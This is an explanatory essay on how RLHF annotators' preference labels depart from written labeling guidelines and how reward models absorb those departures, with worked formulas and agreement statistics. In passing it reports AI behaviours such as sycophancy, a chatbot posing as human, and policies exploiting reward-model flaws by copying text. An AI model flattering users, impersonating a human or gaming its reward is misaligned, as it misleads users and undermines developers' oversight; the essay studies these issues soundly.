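# How annotators' ratings of AI outputs depart from written labeling guidelines, and what reward models learn from them

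## From written guidelines to preference labels and rewards

Companies that build assistants on large language models pay people to judge the models' responses. These annotators (also called raters, labelers or contractors) read a prompt and two responses, then record which response is better, following the company's written guidelines. The company uses many thousands of these records to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any response. The company then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

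The guidelines affect the finished model only through the annotators' choices. If annotators follow a surface cue, such as length or a confident tone, instead of the guidelines, the company trains its reward model on that cue. A departure is a label that differs from what the guidelines require. How much a departure matters depends on how labels become rewards and on what the company asked its annotators to do.

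### One comparison, start to finish

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines that NVIDIA used with about 1,000 US annotators. In one worked example, the prompt is a paragraph about a pop song, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it contains any religious comments. One response is "No", and the other is a full sentence with the same meaning. The guideline writers gave both full marks for correctness, but they gave "No" 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and the sentence only 3, presumably because the user had asked for a yes or a no.

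An annotator who judges as the guideline writers did will prefer "No". That choice is a preference label, a record that response y1 beat response y0 for prompt x. An annotator who finds one-word answers curt will produce the opposite record, which has the same form.

Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer a response, but most of that detail is lost before training. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) discarded comparisons where the annotator had picked the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally.

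The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r(x, y). To get from pairs to numbers, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y0)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers y1. If y1 scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%; at two points it is 88%, and at three points 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices more probable, by lowering the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

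Suppose the reward model currently scores "No" one point above the full sentence. If the annotator chose "No", the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose the sentence, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores the other way, nearly three times as hard. The formula uses the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the guidelines.

One annotator's habits can also enter the data many times over. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They had annotators rank between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. (They kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled them.)

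In the last step, the developers train the policy, which is the language model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses that score well. Ouyang's team subtracted a penalty from the score as the policy drifted from its starting point, to keep it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on helpfulness labels predicted fairly accurately how often annotators would prefer one response over another, but its scores became unreliable once training had pushed them much higher. If enough annotators preferred full sentences, the policy would learn to answer yes-or-no questions in full sentences, even though nobody at the company had written that down as a goal.

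Some developers train reward models without pairwise comparisons. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA trained one to predict the annotators' numerical ratings directly. Such models depend on annotators in the same way as models trained on pairs.

### What companies tell annotators to do

Outsiders normally don't see labeling instructions, as Lambert points out, so the few public examples matter a lot. The best known is InstructGPT's. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each term. Helpfulness included writing clearly, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. Truthfulness included refuting a false premise instead of hedging about it.

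The guidelines also say that when these criteria conflict, truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness for most tasks. However, annotators should prefer an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless if the task doesn't seem high-stakes, as medical advice or a loan application would be. In borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The excerpt ends by telling them to use their "best judgment".

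That rule is fairly definite, but it leaves annotators a good deal of discretion, meaning room to judge where the written principles conflict or don't decide the case. Two careful annotators can choose differently between "much" and "slightly" while both following the rule.

Annotators used the published text for the final evaluations of the model. When they produced the training labels, they had followed the opposite priority, with helpfulness first. A researcher who checked the training labels against the published excerpt would therefore mistake many labels that followed the instructions for departures. The instructions also changed during the project, and the researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so part of the working standard was never in the excerpt. The order of priorities still varies between clients and vendors. The template in Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*,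 from a company that supplies annotators, ranks helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness.

NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind, *HelpSteer* (2023), split the judgment into five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), with written criteria for every rating level. The verbosity and complexity ratings are descriptive, and neither end of their scales is good or bad. An annotator can rate a response as very wordy and still give it the top rating for helpfulness.

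*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a more detailed successor to these guidelines, which ranks the attributes by priority for choosing between two responses. Overall helpfulness comes first and should drive the strength of the preference, followed by correctness, coherence, length and complexity. Annotators should weigh the impact of errors instead of counting them. For example, if a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city is better than one with the right date and city but the wrong winner.

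Under these guidelines, length should normally have no direct effect on the ranking, but if an annotator considers two responses tied, the shorter one should get a slight preference. Preferring the longer of two otherwise equal responses is therefore a clear departure from the guidelines, whereas most guidelines leave such cases open. Even here, the wording is inconsistent, since one passage says annotators should prefer the shorter response in a tie, while another only calls a preference based on length "acceptable". And the mildest grade, "slightly better", covers differences that are "a matter of personal preference".

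*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) came between these two datasets. NVIDIA told its annotators to concentrate on the substance of responses, and its researchers then used a language model to classify the annotators' written reasons for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors linked to sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance worked. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotators who know they should ignore style have reason not to mention it even if it swayed them.

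*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), the most recent account of such work, reported in the news site 404 Media that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation in view. Internal documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as if it were human. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review. Readers often prefer flattering replies, so reducing sycophancy can require contractors to mark down the response they like.

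Anthropic's early practice was very different. Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Annotators chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The researchers chose which annotators to keep by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter them by how well their labels matched other people's. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of checking.

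The researchers did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, but they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only honest answers. Annotators still often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, which the researchers described as probably among the simplest lies to debunk. It seems that annotators did little fact-checking.

### Adherence and agreement

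Two measurements recur in this field, and people easily confuse them. One is adherence, the share of labels that match the guidelines, counting only comparisons where the guidelines require a particular choice. If the guidelines settle 200 comparisons and annotators make the required choice in 150, adherence is 75%. In Anthropic's early data, almost no comparisons count toward adherence, apart from those settled by the rule about honesty.

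Agreement is how often annotators give the same label, whether or not it matches the guidelines. It is most simply measured as a percentage. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues reported about 63% agreement between annotators and Anthropic's researchers, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

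A raw percentage flatters the annotators, since two people tossing coins over two responses would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is one half, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate becomes a kappa of about 0.45. For graded ratings, researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

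On that weighted measure, agreement about helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 project rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.706 later. The team had clarified how the guidelines applied to edge cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. It had also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest of up to five ratings for each response. Those last two steps raise agreement even if no annotator understands the guidelines better, so the gain can't be used to measure how much understanding improved.

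Agreement among annotators does not show that they followed the guidelines. If three annotators all pick the longer of two tied responses, they agree perfectly, but all three are wrong under NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whether low agreement is a problem depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, the designers write one view into the guidelines, and annotators apply it even if they disagree. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the data work like survey responses.

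In a prescriptive project, disagreement between annotators means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and either problem needs fixing. In a descriptive project, disagreement may be what the researchers wanted to find, or it may come from carelessness. The researchers will struggle to tell which, because the project doesn't specify a right answer.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They asked the first group whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They asked the other two groups whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and gave the second group detailed guidelines and the third only a short definition.

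| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a relative of Cohen's for more than two annotators. The first group's percentage is close to InstructGPT's but its kappa is far lower, which implies that roughly four in five labels fell on the same side, so that chance alone produced much of the agreement.)

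The third group had a definition and a question that discouraged personal opinion, but its members agreed with each other no more than people whom the researchers had simply asked for their feelings. The posts that divided them also didn't differ systematically from those that divided the first group. A short definition seems to leave people to fall back on their own views. This was a small study of a yes-or-no question about hate speech, and choosing between two long chatbot answers is a messier task. The study also measured agreement, so it can't show directly that the second group applied the guidelines correctly. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that a line or two defining "helpful" will stop annotators from relying on their own idea of helpfulness.

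Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing prescriptive and descriptive labeling, because the resulting data neither measure annotators' opinions nor encode one view consistently. RLHF guidelines often mix the two. InstructGPT's annotators had a ranked list of criteria to apply, which is prescriptive, and then a tie-breaking question about which answer they would rather receive, which is descriptive.

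### When a departure is a mistake

When an annotator clearly goes against the written guidelines, calling the rating an error assumes that the annotator's job was to do what the designers would have done. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this is one of three jobs annotators might have, and that developers rarely say which one they mean.

The first is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, and should answer as they think the designers would. The designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened annotators partly by how well their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75%. Under extension, it makes sense to test annotators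 against "gold" labels, which are answers the designers fixed in advance.

Here a departure is an error, though the error may be the guideline writer's. If the guidelines misstate the designers' view, an annotator can break the written rule and still choose what the designers would have chosen.

In the second job, annotators supply evidence about something that the designers' opinion doesn't settle, either a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, or a community's view, such as whether people find it offensive when a model repeats crude song lyrics. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work in this group. If the guidelines contain an outdated dose and a nurse working as an annotator prefers the response with the current one, the nurse's label departs from the guidelines but is correct. Designers who threw it out for breaking the rule would lose the evidence they had hired the nurse to provide.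 The case for keeping departures is even stronger with community standards, because if most annotators find offensive what the guidelines call acceptable, their disagreement is the information the designers wanted. Annotators can make mistakes in this role, as the broken web addresses show, but a mistake here means getting the facts or the community's view wrong, and conflict with the guidelines is at most a hint of one.

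The third job is to decide, with authority, how a model should behave. Annotators may have this authority because of whom they represent, much as a legislature does. Coyne suggests this for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. A panel with real authority doesn't err by deciding against the designers' draft, and designers who overrule it are taking back the decision-making power. However, the panel's rulings about harm must still reflect a reasonable view of harm, and the designers must have agreed to be bound by its decisions.

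Coyne argues that people on a company's payroll can hold authority over the company, since organizations often create such roles, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. That seems right in principle, but it describes very little of the annotation discussed so far. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no such authority and that a group can have it only if it is a random or representative sample of the population. Contractors screened for agreement with researchers are not such a sample. In ordinary commercial work, the question is usually whether annotators are extending the designers' judgment or informing it.

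Annotators often aren't told whose standards to apply. An instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", for example, doesn't specify whether to follow company policy, the annotator's own standards or the community's. Coyne suspects that this partly explains why agreement is so often low, because some annotators may be guessing at what the designers want while others report what they believe. This conjecture fits the result for the short definition in the hate-speech experiment.

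Coyne proposes splitting up the work so that each quality has its own process. Tone and style would mostly fall under extension, since a company may decide how its product talks. On that view, a contractor who rewards ChatGPT for posing as human has made a mistake. Factual accuracy would fall under evidence. But most preference labels cover a whole response. When one goes against the guidelines, the company can't tell from the label alone whether the annotator ignored a rule about tone or knew something about the dose.

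## Measuring departures by checking labels against written rules

To count departures, someone has to work out which response the guidelines required for each pair and compare it with the annotator's choice. Working out the required response is the hard part, since guidelines are a few pages of prose and don't list the answers for thousands of pairs.

Researchers can determine the label that the guidelines call for in three ways. The people who wrote the guidelines can label the same pairs of responses that the annotators did. A language model can apply the guidelines to those pairs. Or people can record plain facts about each response, such as whether it contains a false statement, and a fixed rule can turn those facts into a label. All three methods produce some wrong labels, and when that happens, an annotator who followed the guidelines can be counted as departing from them.

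### Labels by the guidelines' authors

An early OpenAI project showed why researchers might want to check annotators' choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), annotators read a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries. The brief instructions said that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. A policy trained on the annotators' choices learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles in a parallel task. Annotators preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

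The researchers had hoped for summaries that did more than copy. They concluded that the annotators had judged a different kind of quality from the one they wanted the model to learn, perhaps because checking mainly for copied text is fast. To measure the disagreement, two of the researchers labeled 100 of the same questions. They picked the same summary 61% of the time, but a researcher and an annotator agreed only 38% of the time. Random picking would give 25% agreement.

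The annotators probably departed little, if at all, from their written guidelines. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had told the annotators to penalize copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate, which the instructions did ask for. The annotators did depart from what the researchers had in mind. A researcher's label reflects the guidelines plus everything the researcher forgot to write down, so checking annotators against it can count them as breaking a rule that was never in the text. That mismatch is still worth knowing about if the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgment, but the remedy is to rewrite the guidelines.

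Comparing how often annotators agree with each other and with the researchers can roughly distinguish a missing rule from carelessness. On the summaries, annotators agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the researchers (38%), which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers didn't hold. On another task, picking the most positive continuation of a story, they agreed with the researchers more often (44%) than with each other (38%), which looks more like error-prone attempts to apply the researchers' standard. The researcher figures have margins of error of five points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

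OpenAI designed its next summarization project to bring annotators' labels closer to the researchers' own. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few annotators, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators practiced on a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It then continued to measure agreement, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and fired the weakest performers.

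The instructions listed six qualities in decreasing order of weight, from "essence" to style. They gave no firm rule for trading one off against another, which annotators were expected to learn "through practice and feedback". Much of the standard was therefore in the feedback, so for a project like this it is better to check annotators' labels against the researchers' own labels than against the written instructions.

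The effort seems to have worked. On the kind of pair that the researchers had checked most, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Raw percentages from the two projects aren't comparable, because one asked for the best of four and the other for the better of two. Kappa puts them on one scale. (The values here follow from the published percentages, taking chance agreement as 25% for four options and 50% for two.)

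| Project | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | Researcher and annotator | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 0.54 |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Researcher and annotator | 63% | 0.26 |

The researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both OpenAI projects, but the annotators' agreement with them changed. Closer training and supervision is the obvious explanation, though the team also switched to collecting labels in large batches, which made quality control easier.

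Annotators agreed with researchers more often (77%) than researchers agreed with each other (73%). The gap is within the margins of error, but it could also be real if annotators apply the guidelines more accurately than researchers do. Suppose every pair of outputs has one right answer under the guidelines, a researcher finds it with probability q, an annotator finds it with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 73% if q is about 84%. An annotator and a researcher agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is then 77% if p is about 90%.

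So 77% agreement with researchers who make mistakes themselves could mean 90% adherence. Varying the researchers' 73% by its four-point margin of error gives estimates from 87% to 94%. The estimate deserves little weight, though, because both assumptions are generous. The researchers described the comparisons as quite difficult and subjective, so some pairs may have had no right answer. And annotators who learned from the researchers' feedback probably picked up some of their mistakes, which would raise agreement without raising adherence.

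The rate also depends heavily on which pairs the auditor checks. The 77% comes from summaries by one small model and leaves out every pair on which either side was indifferent. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues put the rate at 73%. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained policy, and the easiest paired a model's summary with a human-written one. Developers today often need to compare two good answers from a strong model, which is closer to the hardest pairs, so the old rates are a poor guide to what an audit would find now.

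For some pairs, the team had labels from several annotators. A single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 77% of the time. If the annotators' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the annotators tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, either because those pairs were hard or because the annotators shared a standard.

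When researchers discussed a pair with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. An auditor who wants reliable reference labels should probably use verdicts that several researchers have discussed, although some of that agreement may come from one person giving in to another. Such verdicts are slow to produce. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) makes the more modest recommendation of comparing annotators with more than one researcher, in case a single researcher's judgments are unusual. The paper also suggests checking whether longer summaries get higher ratings, which requires no researcher verdicts. This check takes little effort, but a positive result wouldn't prove that annotators departed from the guidelines, because a longer summary can include more of the post and OpenAI's 2020 instructions ranked essence well above conciseness.

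Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Candidates for the job had taken a screening test with a 75% cutoff for agreement with researchers. Neither figure measures how often the training labels matched the researchers' choices. The cutoff was demanding, since researchers on the summarization project had agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but people may well take more care on a screening test than they do months into the job.

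For their 2022 assistant, Anthropic's researchers later measured how often annotators agreed with them on about 320 comparisons. They called the 63% agreement rate poor compared with OpenAI's figures, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. Because the annotators had mostly used their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", the figure mainly reflects how closely those ideas matched the researchers'.

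Annotators' rate of agreement with researchers becomes less informative once a company uses it to manage them. OpenAI hired, coached and fired summarization annotators partly based on this rate, so a high rate partly shows that the remaining annotators had learned to predict the researchers' judgments. This is a drawback when the company wants independent evidence from its annotators.

### A language model applying the text

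A language model can label tens of thousands of pairs, compared with the few hundred that researchers can label themselves, and it can apply the rules one at a time. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way to study discretion, a concept from legal theory that describes the latitude judges have where legal principles conflict or give no answer.

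Buyl and colleagues used 21 short principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project for drawing up chatbot principles with input from users. The principles include being as helpful to the user as possible, not making racist or sexist statements, and not acting as if giving official professional advice. For each pair of responses and each principle c, GPT-4o picked the response that followed the principle better, or neither. The result was recorded as Pref_c, which is 1 if the principle favors response y1, −1 if it favors y0, and 0 if it favors neither. The annotator's choice was recorded the same way, as Pref_a. Multiplying the two gives 1 if the annotator sided with the principle and −1 if the annotator went against it.

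Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus.** At least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other. If someone needs an emergency number, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number", and no principle objects.
- **Conflict.** At least two principles favor different responses. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts.
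- **Indifference.** No principle favors either response.

An annotator has discretion in the last two groups. In the first, the principles settle the matter, and Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary to choose against them. An annotator's arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which this happens, ignoring pairs where the annotator expressed no preference:

arbitrariness(a) = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 for some c, given consensus and Pref_a ≠ 0)

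For conflicts they measure supremacy, or how often one principle beats another in the annotator's choices:

supremacy(c over c′) = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = 1, given Pref_c × Pref_c′ = −1 and Pref_a ≠ 0)

Here is an invented example with three principles and eight pairs. Each cell gives the favored response.

| Pair | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Avoid professional advice | Group | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
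| 1 | y1 | – | – | Consensus | y1 |
| 2 | y1 | y1 | – | Consensus | y0 |
| 3 | – | y0 | y0 | Consensus | y0 |
| 4 | – | y1 | – | Consensus | y1 |
| 5 | y1 | y0 | – | Conflict | y0 |
| 6 | y0 | y1 | – | Conflict | y1 |
| 7 | y1 | y0 | y0 | Conflict | y1 |
| 8 | – | – | – | Indifference | y1 |

Four pairs show consensus, and the annotator went against it once, on pair 2, so arbitrariness is 25%. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict on pairs 5, 6 and 7. The annotator followed "avoid harm" on pairs 5 and 6 and "be helpful" on pair 7, so the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is two in three, and the reverse is one in three.

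Removing "be helpful" from the list turns pair 1 into a case of indifference and pairs 5, 6 and 7 into cases of consensus. The annotator now disagrees with the consensus on two pairs out of six, so arbitrariness rises to 33% although no label has changed. An arbitrariness rate therefore depends on the list of principles as well as on the annotator.

Buyl and colleagues then converted the supremacy figures into one priority weight per principle. The method resembles chess ratings and uses the same formula as a reward model, so sigmoid(w_c − w_c′) predicts how often principle c wins over principle c′. A supremacy of two in three corresponds to a difference in weights of about 0.7.

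They applied all this to human labels in two public datasets. One was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the data from Anthropic's 2022 project, with 2,354 test pairs. The other was PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, with 16,422. In both, 15–20% of pairs involved a conflict, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Human labels went against a consensus in 28.9% of cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. (An annotator tossing a coin would score 50%.)

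Neither figure measures how closely annotators followed their guidelines, because the annotators never received the 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues chose the list themselves, since neither dataset comes with a complete statement of the principles behind it. Anthropic's annotators tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, relying mostly on their own judgment. The annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF worked with 19 categories of harm and judged helpfulness and safety separately.

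A single principle is enough to create a consensus, which makes the mismatch worse. Suppose two responses both refuse to explain how to pick a lock, and one adds a useful tip about finding a locksmith. "Be helpful" favors the response with the tip and the other 20 principles favor neither, so the pair counts as having a consensus. An annotator looking only for harm has no reason to prefer either response, and will go against the consensus about half the time. In the PKU data, the rate of disagreement varied with the question annotators were asked. Labels for helpfulness went against the consensus 20.0% of the time, and labels for safety 14.0%.

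GPT-4o judged what each principle required, and when the researchers prompted it for its own overall preference, it went against the consensus in under 1% of cases. That suggests the consensus is close to GPT-4o's own preference. To control for order bias, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and excluded the cases in which the order changed its answer, which were 0.7% of cases on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. These low rates show that GPT-4o is consistent, but it could still misapply a principle the same way every time.

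Even a modest error rate would matter. Imagine that the annotators really had received the principles. If they depart in a share d of consensus cases, and the judge gets the consensus wrong in a share e, independently, then the measured rate is

m = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

The auditor measured a departure rate (m) of 28.9%. The true rate would be about 24% if the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and about 15%, roughly half the measured rate, if the judge is wrong 20% of the time.

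Buyl and colleagues compare current practice to a "kangaroo court" in which annotators have unchecked power, but the 28.9% figure doesn't support so harsh a conclusion. Their priority rankings are also less alarming than they might look. On HH-RLHF, human labels gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and the lowest to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. The researchers themselves point out that people whose task was to spot harm would be expected to produce that order. Their complaint about transparency is better founded, because the labels reflected priorities that nobody had written down.

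The method would be more useful to a company that ran it on its own guidelines. If annotators had read the same rules that the model applies, going against a consensus would be a departure, except where the judge had made an error. The company could estimate how often the judge errs by having the people who wrote the guidelines check a sample of its verdicts. It would also need to account for ranked criteria, which Buyl and colleagues left out of their study. Where the guidelines put one criterion strictly above another, annotators have no discretion when the two conflict. The higher criterion should always win, so its supremacy can be read as an adherence rate. Few guidelines are that strict. InstructGPT's guidelines allowed a response that was only slightly less truthful to win if it was much more helpful, and a judge would need discretion to apply that exception, just as the annotators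 did.

### A verdict computed from recorded facts

Asking annotators for less judgment might avoid the problem. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that instead of choosing the best summary, annotators could describe what was wrong with one. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both are flaws. An auditor could go further and have people record only whether certain features are present, then apply the guidelines to those records to decide which response is better. For example, if the rule is that a response with an invented fact loses to one without, annotators would only need to record whether each response contains an invented fact.

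This assumes that people judge facts the same way whether or not a verdict depends on them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found it false. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 photos or short texts for each code and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

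One group answered only factual questions. They saw the item and said whether each of the three features was present, without knowing that a rule existed. The researchers then applied the rule for them, so that if a participant ticked any feature, the item counted as a violation. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged every item. (The researchers call the two conditions "descriptive" and "normative". Their "descriptive" has a different meaning from Röttger's, which refers to annotators giving their own views.)

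The two groups reached different verdicts, even though the rule depended only on the three features. In all four settings, applying the rule to the reported features yielded more violations than people found when asked directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed by a statistically significant margin on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals where members of the first group disagreed with each other.

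Some of this may come from errors adding up across features. If a person wrongly ticks each of three features 10% of the time, independently, and any one feature counts as a violation, 27% of innocent items will be marked as violations. But people who knew about the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than people who didn't. That comparison isn't quite fair, since someone who has just said "no violation" has little reason to tick a feature as justification. However, when Balagopalan and colleagues asked about the features before the verdict, they found no significant change in the verdicts.

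The researchers also tested other explanations. Because "high skin exposure" might mean something different in an office, a third group answered the factual questions after learning the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the direct verdicts. It also did not matter whether the question was about violating the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases because a wrongful verdict could harm someone, while a factual mistake only misdescribes a photo.

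Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, taking people's direct verdicts as correct. Classifiers trained on the computed verdicts were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. On the forum comments, where results were noisy, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

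None of this shows which group was right. The study used direct verdicts as the target because it was about automating human judgment, and it leaves open whether people should settle the facts first or start from the verdict. For an audit of annotators, the answer depends on what the guidelines require. If any unsupported statement caps the score, an annotator who excuses a small one has departed from the guidelines. Under OpenAI's 2020 instructions for scoring summaries, for example, a summary with anything in it that wasn't in the post, however small, could get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. If the guidelines instead call for best judgment, leniency is allowed, and checking labels against verdicts computed from the facts will wrongly count lenient ones as departures.

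The study also looked at labels for single items, whereas most preference labels compare two. An annotator who is equally lenient toward both responses may still rank them correctly, so the gap could be smaller for comparisons. The gap should matter most when only one response has a borderline flaw.

Companies may already have the records they need for this kind of check. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the outputs for a prompt and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. Suppose an annotator marked one output as making something up and another as having none of these problems, but ranked the first higher. If the guidelines put truthfulness first, that ranking would probably depart from them, and the auditor wouldn't need to dispute the annotator's view of the facts.

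The same person supplied the facts and the verdict, which can bias the check. If people who are about to pass judgment notice fewer flaws, as Balagopalan and colleagues found, annotators will tend to leave the box unticked for a response they already like, and the check will miss the departure. An auditor who instead gets the facts from other people who don't know the rule will find too many departures.

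## What agreement between annotators reveals and hides

Measuring agreement requires only two people's labels for the same pair of outputs, while checking labels against written rules takes researchers' time or a judge they can trust. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of those who had managed annotators tried to reach high agreement, partly because they expected outsiders to distrust their data without it. Several acknowledged that high agreement doesn't make labels correct.

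### Agreement without adherence

Suppose a batch has 100 pairs of responses and, under the guidelines, the longer response is better in 60 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. Two annotators who always choose the longer response will agree on every pair, but their choices will match the guidelines on only 60.

Suppose two annotators try to apply the guidelines. Each makes the required choice 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%) and when both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%), which adds up to 74.5% of the time.

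| Annotators | Agreement | Kappa | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 100% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Apply the guidelines with some mistakes | 74.5% | 0.49 | 85% |

A company that kept the team with the higher agreement would keep the one that ignored the guidelines. Kappa points the same way, because it corrects for chance but not for a shared habit. (The values assume that the longer response appears first in half the pairs, so chance agreement is 50%.)

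If the guidelines determine the right choice for every pair of responses, agreement between two annotators sets an upper limit on their average adherence, equal to (1 + agreement) / 2. This is because exactly one of them has departed from the guidelines whenever they choose different responses. Two annotators who agree on 74.5% of pairs therefore can't average more than about 87% adherence. Agreement sets no useful lower limit, because both annotators may be wrong whenever they agree.

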